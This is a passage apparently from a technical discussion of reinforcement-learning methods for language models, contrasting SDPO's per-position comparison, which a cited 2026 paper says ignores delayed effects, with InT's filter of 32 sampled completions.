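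*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that SDPO compares the two sets of predictions one position at a time. If an early choice causes problems later, the disagreement appears at the later tokens, and the update doesn't attribute it to the early choice. The full gradient has a term for these delayed effects, but SDPO omits it, and the paper proves that this can produce a worse policy even in a two-step problem. InT handles delayed effects crudely but directly, since its filter has the model finish the solution 32 times and keeps a replacement step only if at least one attempt succeeds.
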